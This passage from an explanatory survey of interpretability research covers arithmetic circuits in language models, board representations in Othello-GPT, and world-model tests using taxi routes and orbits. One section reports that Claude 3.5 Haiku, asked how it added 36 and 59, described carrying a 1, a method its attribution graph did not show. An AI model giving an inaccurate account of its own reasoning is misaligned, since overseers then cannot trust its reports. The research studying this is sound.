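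The helix account also fits Llama 3.1 less well. Patching in a helix for one of the input numbers worked, but a helix for the sum recovered less of the effect at the last position than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified or additional procedure, partly because the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 look different from those in GPT-J.

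### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, rather than starting from a formula, to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, as they had for the sentence about Dallas. To make these graphs, they first trained a second network to reproduce the output of Claude's MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are usually easier to interpret than neurons.

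The researchers then ran a single prompt through this replacement, keeping the attention weights from the original model, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Error terms made up for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. Finally, they removed minor contributions and grouped similar features by hand. The graph for 36 + 59 contained two main pathways:

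- **Rough size:** a feature for adding something near 57 led to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This activated a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 led to one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. This activated a feature for sums that end in 5.

The estimate of 92 and the final digit 5 together give 95, because no other number ending in 5 is as close to 92. The estimate can be off by 3 without changing the answer. No step in this account carries a 1, because the estimate is enough to choose between 85 and 95.

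The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Such entries are useful because a simple neuron, which becomes active when its inputs add up to more than a threshold, cannot detect every sum of 5 and nothing else. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the two pairs of sums have the same combined input. But if one layer recognises particular pairs of digits, a later layer can collect all the pairs with the same sum.

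Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for the same table entry active in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of citations, it was active when Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of steadily rising costs and in a table of astronomical measurements, where one measurement began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

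Claude can also use such a result as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering "9", but together with features for the type of expression they also contributed to the right answer, 27. A model that stored only answers to whole questions could not reuse them in these ways. The memorised table entry covers only one pair of digits, but the model applies it wherever that pair has to be added.

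### Claude's description of its own method

When asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method is correct, but it is not the one in the attribution graph for this conversation, which contained the same two pathways as the graph for the bare sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

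An attribution graph is incomplete, so the model could still carry a 1 somewhere this graph does not show. The method worked well on about a quarter of prompts, and this graph comes from one of them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, says that even for short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

### One mechanism at several levels

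The accounts of addition as a helix, as two pathways and as pattern-matching neurons may describe the same parts. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be following the peak of a long wave, and one that responds to results ending in 8 could be following a wave with a period of 10. Claude's two pathways also resemble the long and short waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2.

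The best evidence for this view comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first added 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converted 14 into February, even though it represents the months on a circle and might have found the answer by moving six steps round it.

The researchers showed this by patching. When they copied the relevant activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. When they copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, it tended to answer "February". Even when the model got a question wrong, such as the one about twenty months after October, the patched addition often produced the correct sum (here, 30), so the mistake was in converting the sum back into a month.

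Feucht and colleagues then trained probes on ordinary additions to find waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Changing activations along the directions these probes found also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. In one example, the model would add 4 to March, the third month, and get 7, or July. Steering it towards 6 should change the answer to June. But the researchers had to make the changes ten times as strong as the natural signal, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect the answer.

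The addition itself depended on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. They formed separate groups, each of which computed the sum for a wave of one period. In this model, at least some important neurons and the circles of the helix are thus parts of one mechanism. This mechanism is more general than a collection of unrelated rules, because the same 28 neurons add numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

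Other evidence suggests that waves are only part of the explanation. Some of the heuristics in Llama 3 do not match the periods of the helix. Divisibility by 8, for example, repeats every eight numbers, and the rule that a number minus itself is 0 does not depend on a wave. The 28 neurons would also be less than 1% of the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues examined for each operator. A good fit is not conclusive either, because any pattern over a limited range of numbers can be written as a sum of enough waves, and these fits are informative only because they needed so few.

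Waves also explain some models better than others. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites evidence that many families of language models represent numbers as waves. But Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found that waves explain much less in Gemma 4 12B, a recent Google model. They searched its activations for directions that control the answer. The directions that best matched waves recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

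Gemma 4 nevertheless represents results in a common way. Juan and colleagues gave it additions and subtractions as text and as images. For each combination of operation and format, they found 22 directions that controlled its answers. When the operation stayed the same, directions from text recovered about half of the effect in images, and vice versa. Rotating and rescaling the directions raised this to 91%. The numbers were therefore arranged in nearly the same way for text and images, but along different directions in the model.

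Gemma 4 writes one digit at a time, so its activations might represent only the digit it is about to write. To check this, the researchers isolated 13 directions that do not affect the choice of the current digit. They swapped the activations along these directions between numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The first digit stayed the same, but the second changed to that of the other number in 77.6% of cases. The model had therefore represented the whole number before it began to write. Sutter and colleagues found that searches for controlling directions can construct variables that the model does not use. Tests on new sums and comparisons with random directions reduce this risk but don't remove it.

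### Errors on longer numbers

With longer numbers, a model usually has to write the answer in several tokens, starting from the left. People start from the right because a carried 1 can change every digit to its left. Baeumel and colleagues found groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, but their main experiments used only sums without carrying, so these groups do not explain how models handle carries when writing from the left. The groups for addition and subtraction also shared only 9% to 20% of the 100 most sensitive neurons in each layer.

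Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested six models on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each, using 100 sums for every length and asking for just the answer. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Two types of error accounted for most of the wrong answers:

| Developer | Model | Share of errors of the two types |
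|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |

The first type is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had moved a few places left or right. It was the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three digits, and the Google models by one. Bie and colleagues attribute this to how each model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. A model that misaligns numbers may still have a general method for addition, because a sound method also fails if it receives the wrong digits.

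The second type is a borderline carry, and it caused most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors. The model carries a 1 when a column adds up to only 9, or fails to carry one when it adds up to 10. For 11 + 19, for example, it might give an answer in the twenties instead of 30. These errors seem to occur independently. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, its chance of getting all n of them right is

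(1 – p)ⁿ

With p = 2%, this is 82% for 10 borderline columns and 67% for 20. Even a rare error therefore makes long sums unreliable.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the addition. Its remaining errors came from not using a program or from copying the result incorrectly. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

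### Carrying as a threshold

A model that followed the school method would have no more trouble with a column that adds up to 10 than with one that adds up to 17. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for why borderline columns are harder. They examined Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, while it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, from the columns to the right:

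carry potential = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

The correct carry is the whole part of this number. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds add up to 5, so with the carry, the first digit of the answer is 6. A slightly inaccurate estimate of 1.51 still gives the right carry, but the model could easily mistake 0.98 for 1.01 and carry 1 instead of 0.

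The model's activations fit this explanation. In the last layer, they formed a cluster for each digit, with smaller clusters inside for carries of 0, 1 and 2. Within these smaller clusters, the activations changed gradually with the carry potential, and errors fell mostly in the gaps between clusters. Probes could often read the correct digit from the activations even when the model output the wrong one. Wen and colleagues used these readings to correct many errors as the model generated its answer.

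In the simpler case of two-number sums, a column total of 9 or 10 puts the carry potential close to 1. This would explain the borderline errors that Bie and colleagues found, although they tested other models and did not examine the models' internals. The carry potential also resembles Claude's rough-size pathway, in that an approximate quantity helps settle an exact digit. But most of Wen and colleagues' evidence comes from probes and maps of the activations, which cannot show that Qwen3 uses the carry potential to choose its digits.

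### Carries inside the model and in its written working

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to change a carry inside Olmo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of its later training. The first stage uses worked examples, the second uses preferences between answers, and the third uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

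Probes could read the carries from the model's activations about equally well after the first and third stages, but attempts to use the carries to control the answer mostly failed. Dalton chose pairs of sums in which exchanging a carry of 0 for a carry of 1 should change exactly one digit. A search for controlling directions produced the predicted answer for 1.6% of the pairs after the first stage and 12.5% after the third, and direct activation patching never produced it. The model may spread the carry over many activations, Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places, or the model may have no separate variable for the carry.

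The model can also write out the carries before it answers. After the third stage, written working raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on sums that the model completed both with and without it. Dalton gave each version the working written by the others, and all three did best with the final version's. The later training therefore seems to have made the written steps more useful to all three versions.

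Dalton tested whether the model depended on particular steps by preventing it from attending to them. Blocking only the step that applied a carry had little more effect than blocking a random step, probably because the model recovered the carry from the earlier step that had calculated it. When Dalton blocked both steps, the final version of the model changed the relevant digit more often than when two random steps were blocked. The blocking also disturbed other digits, so the lost carry may not explain the whole effect.

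Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was inaccurate, and it could not have affected the answer because the model wrote it afterward. Olmo-3 writes its carries before its answer, and the answer partly depends on them.

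## Othello: legal moves from many local rules

Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million weights that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. A single move can change the colour of discs in several parts of the board, so the model has a lot to keep track of. It almost always predicts a legal next move, and several groups of researchers have found a record of the whole board in its activations. They know less about how it computes that record, but much of the computation seems to consist of rules that each cover a few squares.

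### The game and the network

Othello has an 8-by-8 board, with four discs in the centre at the start. Black and White take turns placing a disc. A move is legal only if the new disc encloses an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and every enclosed disc flips to the player's colour. For example, if B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black, where the letter gives the row and the number the column, Black can place a disc on A4 to complete the vertical line and turn B4 and C4 black. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

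In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. Nothing in the data indicated that there was a board, that A4 is next to B4, or that discs have colours. Because the moves were random, the network could learn which moves are legal but not which are good. The move it predicted as most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

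To check whether the network had simply stored the games, the researchers trained it again without games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. It predicted an illegal move in only 0.02% of cases, although none of the test sequences were in its training data.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a probe might have computed the board state itself rather than reading it from the network's activations.

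Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by changing the probes' labels from black and white to "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent). Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the colour labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the same rules apply to both, so it needs to represent whose disc is on a square, not the disc's colour.

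A readable board might still have no effect on the predictions, so both groups edited it. They changed the activations until the probes read a different state for one square, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Every illegal move among those predictions and every legal move missing from them counted as an error:

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
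|---|---|---|
| One disc changed, board reachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc changed, board unreachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc flipped (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc erased (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards are the most informative because no legal game leads to them, so the network cannot have stored the right answers. Nanda and colleagues made their edits by adding a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

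The edits work well only if they change several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the represented board to scratch paper that several layers write on while others are already using it. The network does not seem to keep a second copy of the board that a linear probe can read. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the directions that their probes used after layer 5, and newly trained probes did no better than chance.

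The network's representation of the board also has some structure. Ordinary linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead trained a probe that has one code for each square and one for each state, and combines the two. It read the board with 99% accuracy, using less than 60% as many parameters as the linear probes. About 60% of the codes most similar to a square's code belonged to its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than when the researchers trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations. The researchers do not claim that the network itself builds its board from such codes.

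All these results concern the network trained on random games. A version trained on championship games predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and even the more powerful probes misread at least 9.4% of its squares. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) recount in *From States to Dynamics* that this version can also predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Other architectures can learn a board, however. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found evidence of board representations in seven language models.

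### The rule in neuron L1N421

In the summer of 2024, four researchers tried to find out how Othello-GPT computes its board. Empty squares were the easy part, because a square outside the centre is empty until its token appears. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, one of the group's notes, attention heads in the first layer pass along which tokens have appeared. Nanda and colleagues had found that a probe placed just after these heads could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

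Ownership is harder to compute because discs flip. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from the same project, traces part of the computation to L1N421, which is neuron 421 in layer 1. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 7.) The neuron follows this rule:

If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

The rule needs no condition for D4, because D4 is one of the central squares, which are never empty. "The opponent" is the player who has just moved, because the network is about to predict the other player's move. If B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black, Black's disc on A4 leaves all three squares black. The rule is correct here because White moves next, which makes Black the opponent.

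But Black may also place a disc on A4 to flip discs along row A or a diagonal. If B4, C4, D4 and E4 are all white and F4 is empty, nothing in the column flips and the discs remain White's. L1N421 is active anyway and pushes the represented board in the wrong direction. The case study examined the move on A4 in 50 games:

| Correct state of B4 and C4 after the move | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
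| Both belong to the opponent | 37 | Active and right |
| At least one is empty | 6 | Inactive |
| Both are occupied, but at least one belongs to the player about to move | 7 | Active and wrong |

The neuron was therefore right about B4 and C4 in 37 (84%) of the 44 games in which it was active. Later processing corrected the error in the other seven. Probes showed the right owner by the end of layer 1 in one game, layer 3 in four games and layer 4 in two.

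The check on B4 depends on another neuron, L0N377. If B4 appeared earlier in the game, three attention heads carry this information to the position of the A4 move and keep L0N377 inactive. Otherwise, L0N377 activates and suppresses L1N421. There is presumably a similar check on C4, but the case study does not trace it.

Even where L1N421 is right, it accounts for only part of the change in the network's estimate. In the game that first drew attention to it, the rule explained 20% to 25% of the change for C4 between layers 0 and 1. Two other neurons that also favour the opponent in that column contributed much of the rest.

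L1N421 has fixed weights for particular squares, so it cannot apply its rule to A5, B5 and C5. The network needs other neurons for that column, whereas a convolutional network could reuse the same filter. A person who knows Othello uses one rule for every line on the board, but nobody has found a single component of Othello-GPT that does the same.

### Neurons that detect legal moves

Once the network has the board state, it has to find the legal moves. A move is legal if its square is empty and next to a line of the opponent's discs that ends with one of the player's own. A corner has 18 such patterns, because lines run from it in three directions and each can enclose one to six discs. The whole board has 1,036 patterns.

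The 2024 group looked for neurons that detect these patterns, counting a neuron as active when its activation exceeded a threshold. They scored the neurons by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the boards activating the neuron that contain the pattern, and recall is the share of the boards containing the pattern that activate the neuron:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

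Suppose a pattern occurs on 1,000 of 60,000 boards, and a neuron is active on 990 of those and on 10 others. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.99. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a neuron that was never active would be right on 98% of the boards but have a recall and F1 of 0.

Across 60,000 boards, the researchers found 610 neurons that each detect, with an F1 above 0.99, a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns, or 90.6% when the F1 threshold was lowered to 0.9.

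Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. This effect is small, since each move should have a probability of about 10% when ten moves are legal. In layer 7, ablation raised the probability of the move by an average of 15 points. The researchers suggest that the layer 7 neurons lower the probabilities of moves that earlier layers have favoured too strongly, since a network trained on random games should give all legal moves the same probability.

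Some of the network's other clues are much cruder. Illegal moves next to an occupied square tended to have higher logits than other illegal moves, perhaps because every legal move must be next to an occupied square. The researchers also found neurons that depend mainly on how many moves the players have made, and hardly at all on which ones. The move number is a useful clue because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves, and corners and edges are more often legal later.

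Singh and colleagues, who included two of the four researchers, automated the search for such rules. They predicted each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They also tested the rules more strictly. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons that the trees had matched to one pattern, and then compared boards on which only that pattern was present with boards on which only the other was. The table shows how often the probability of the move collapsed, for the 48 squares outside the central 4 by 4 area:

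| Probability left after ablation | Boards with the matching pattern | Boards with the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of its original value | 34% | 8% |
| Below 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Below 1% | 8% | 0.8% |

The move was legal in both cases, so a network with one general test for legal moves should have shown no such difference. But on most boards the probability did not fall sharply even when the pattern matched, and the two groups of boards differed less near the centre. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute, including some that individual neurons and simple rules do not capture.

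### A represented board and a general procedure

Even if Othello-GPT represents the board, it may not produce that representation with a short, general procedure. *MetaOthello* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a world model, which it defines as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the world, and a model of how that state changes.

The evidence that the network represents the board is strong, because the edits change its predictions in the way the rules of Othello require. But the network seems to use many local rules rather than one general procedure. The rule in neuron L1N421 applies to one column and is sometimes wrong. The probes show the network's estimates for many squares rising and falling repeatedly over the first five layers, as they would if many unreliable rules contributed to each estimate. A separate set of neurons handles the legal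 moves for each square.

The network does not rely on the complete board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move onwards, it often computed the right legal moves before the layer where its representation of the whole board became correct. Late in the game most squares are full and an empty one is likely to be legal, so simpler clues may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it was probably using both the board and simpler clues.

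The 2024 group's best guess was that Othello-GPT learned a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm. The one ownership rule they traced in detail explained only part of one change on one square.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, tested single-neuron rules more broadly. One neuron seemed to detect that a new disc on H7, G6 or F5 would flip a diagonal line ending at C2. Maar matched neurons to many rules of this form. For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set the others to their average activations. If those neurons computed the flips, the network should still have represented most of them correctly. In the early layers, the network did no better than when he ablated every neuron. Its accuracy improved only in later layers, where he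 had kept many more neurons.

Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He tested only one kind of rule and checked his code thoroughly on only one example, so a programming error is possible. The result counts against the idea that one or two neurons handle each flip, but it also fits a bag of heuristics in which many neurons each contribute a little. L1N421 alone could not have determined who owned C4, so keeping only the neurons with the clearest rules may remove too much.

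### Sixty moves and eight layers

A transformer cannot follow a game of Othello as a person does, by keeping one board in mind and updating it after every move. An attention head in layer 5 can copy from earlier moves only what layers 0 to 4 computed for them. If the board for move 20 is complete after layer 5, the network can first use it in layer 6 of move 21, when the board for move 21 should already be complete.

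Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would require a layer for each move, or 60 for the longest game, and Othello-GPT has only eight. The model represents which discs the latest move flipped, which such an update would need, but it cannot apply the flips from a whole game one move at a time to work out the board. The hand-built version of BERT that solved logic puzzles had a similar limit, but none of its puzzles needed more steps than it could perform.

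The network therefore has to work from partly computed earlier boards. Maar found attention heads that seem to do this by copying each disc's owner from previous moves. They give more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc, so the result resembles a weighted average of earlier estimates. A simplified version of this account matched the attention layers' output for 82% of occupied squares. Applying rules that are usually right and then correcting the errors may be a sensible way to improve such estimates in eight layers.

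This weakens any inference from Othello-GPT to neural networks in general. Its local rules might reflect a tendency of training to find heuristics, or they might be close to the best that eight layers allow. However, the limit rules out only one long chain of updates, not every compact procedure, and it does not explain why the network uses the move number as a clue. Some repetition is also unavoidable, because a transformer has to check all the squares at once and each neuron has fixed weights. Even an ordinary program with one general rule for legal moves performs a long series of local checks when it runs.

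Some later results fit the idea that Othello-GPT depends on partly computed information. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares a normally trained Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training does not encourage it to prepare information at one move for use at later moves. The myopic model represented the board much worse. But its training was also less stable and it predicted moves less accurately, so its poor board representation may be partly due to its being a worse model overall.

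Errors also become more common as the game goes on. Maar found that in each layer the represented board is very accurate up to some point in the game and then deteriorates. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, a stricter test than checking only its top prediction, reached 7.1% at move 58. Either a shortage of layers or local rules that are less reliable on crowded boards could cause this. Cao and colleagues also trained probes that distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones, such as a move to an occupied square, but they leave open whether the signals these probes detect affect the network's choice of move.

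No work up to November 2026 settles how the network computes its board. Lee and colleagues describe the finished representation but did not study how the network produces it, and the evidence from seven language models also covers only the representation. A transformer with more than 60 layers would have enough layers for the move-by-move procedure. If it still learned rules like that of L1N421, a lack of layers could not be the reason.

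## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate predictions without the underlying map or law

Researchers had to examine Othello-GPT's activations to find out whether it represents the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests that need only a network's predictions. They applied these tests mainly to transformers that give directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the street map shows which directions are correct.

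### Legal turns in Manhattan

Each training example was one ride, written as a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N", "E" and "SW". Nothing in the data indicated where the 4,580 intersections lie or which of them the 9,846 streets connect. The start and end points came from real taxi records, and the researchers generated the routes between them in three ways. They trained one transformer on shortest paths, another on "noisy" shortest paths, with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

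All three transformers proposed a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible. But a network can make legal moves without representing where it is. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A move is legal if the chosen column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

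### Same place, same continuations

Two positions can allow the same next move but differ in which moves are legal several steps later, so Vafa and colleagues tested longer continuations. They relied on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that in a system with a finite number of states, two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. For a taxi, the state is the current intersection and the destination.

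The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The researchers had the transformer continue the first route 30 times, using only directions to which it assigned a probability above 1%. They then checked whether it also assigned each of those directions more than 1% after the second route. The pair failed if any direction fell below 1%.

The distinction test uses routes that lead to different states. Suppose a taxi can go north from either of two intersections, but can then turn east only if it began at the first. The continuation "north, east" then distinguishes the two intersections, although "north" alone does not. Recall is the share of such continuations that the transformer accepts after a route to the first intersection and rejects after a route to the second. Precision is the share of the transformer's distinctions that are correct.

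| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Correct map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk transformer distinguished different places almost perfectly, but it failed the compression test about half the time. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers compared only the next direction, so the failures appeared only in longer continuations.

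Training data made a similar difference in Othello, where a model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. The researchers also gave GPT-4 puzzles about the seating order of three people. It solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 for compression when different clues allowed the same arrangements.

### Impossible streets and forced detours

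Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the transformers' routes implied. Their program kept the real intersections and invented a street only when the real streets could not account for a route. For the random-walk transformer, the resulting map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors could not explain the transformer's map.

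In a further test, they sometimes replaced the transformer's chosen direction with a random legal one, as if the driver had met a closed road. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

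A detour usually takes a taxi off the shortest path, and the first transformer had no training examples of such routes. The random-walk transformer had trained on many roundabout routes and performed well until the researchers forced most of its moves. When they forced the move to which it assigned the lowest probability, again 75% of the time, 51% of its routes were valid.

### The map inside the random-walk transformer

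Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a nearly complete map of the city in the random-walk transformer's activations. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. A probe could also predict where each street led, with 89% accuracy for intersections left out of its training. MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) was therefore wrong about this transformer when it reported that the model gave directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

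To check whether the transformer uses this map, the researchers placed the taxi one move from its destination and edited the activations to represent a different intersection, also one move away but in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the transformer chose the move that would have been right from the new intersection. When the researchers used the activations for random intersections instead, it did so in 8% of cases.

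The transformer also has a separate signal for the destination's direction. When the researchers removed it, over 99% of moves remained legal, but the taxi reached 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the way the transformer stores the map. The activation patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the correct one is weak, a wrong one can become stronger and cause an illegal turn. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% in rides like those used to reconstruct the map, where they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

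The researchers also repeated the compression test on 146 pairs of routes. The activations represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. Moving the destination farther away reduced the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the transformer still correctly represented where the continuations started. The test had therefore detected unreliable navigation on long, unusual rides, even though the map itself was sound. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with forced detours from 63% to 72%. A weak position signal therefore explains some of the failures, but many remained after the signal was strengthened.

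The original verdict is better supported for the other two transformers. Only 13% of intersections reached 90% accuracy in the shortest-path transformer, and 17% in the noisy one. Vafa and colleagues had reported 91% accuracy for a probe on the shortest-path transformer, but they averaged over positions in rides, so busy intersections counted for more. The behavioural tests correctly identified the transformer with the best map, but they could not distinguish remaining errors in the map from errors in how the transformer used it.

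Changes in training can reduce these errors. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer of a different size on the same random walks, with six passes through the data instead of one. It scored 0.65 for compression, and 85% of its routes were valid when the researchers forced random detours on 75% of moves. They then trained another transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next direction, which rewards it for summarising the route so far. It scored 0.71 for compression, and 95% of its routes were valid. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a different change to training also improved compression on the harder shortest-path data.

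### Planetary orbits and small new tasks

A map of Manhattan is a list of places and connections, whereas a law of physics is a single rule that covers endless cases. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other problems:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

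Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

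The researchers then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a network extends a few examples of a new task to new cases. Many possible rules fit those examples, so the network's answers indicate which regularities it tends to follow, a tendency known as its inductive bias. Unlike the probes described so far, this one does not read the network's activations.

In Newton's physics, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with a different weighted sum of these quantities as the answer, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. If the transformer generalized from the examples according to the state, its copies should have given similar answers for similar states. They often did not, and they often gave similar answers for very different states.

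### Five laws of gravity

The force itself was another new task. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force on a planet in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of its predictions. Each sample produced a different law:

| Sample | Force proportional to |
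|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r – 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

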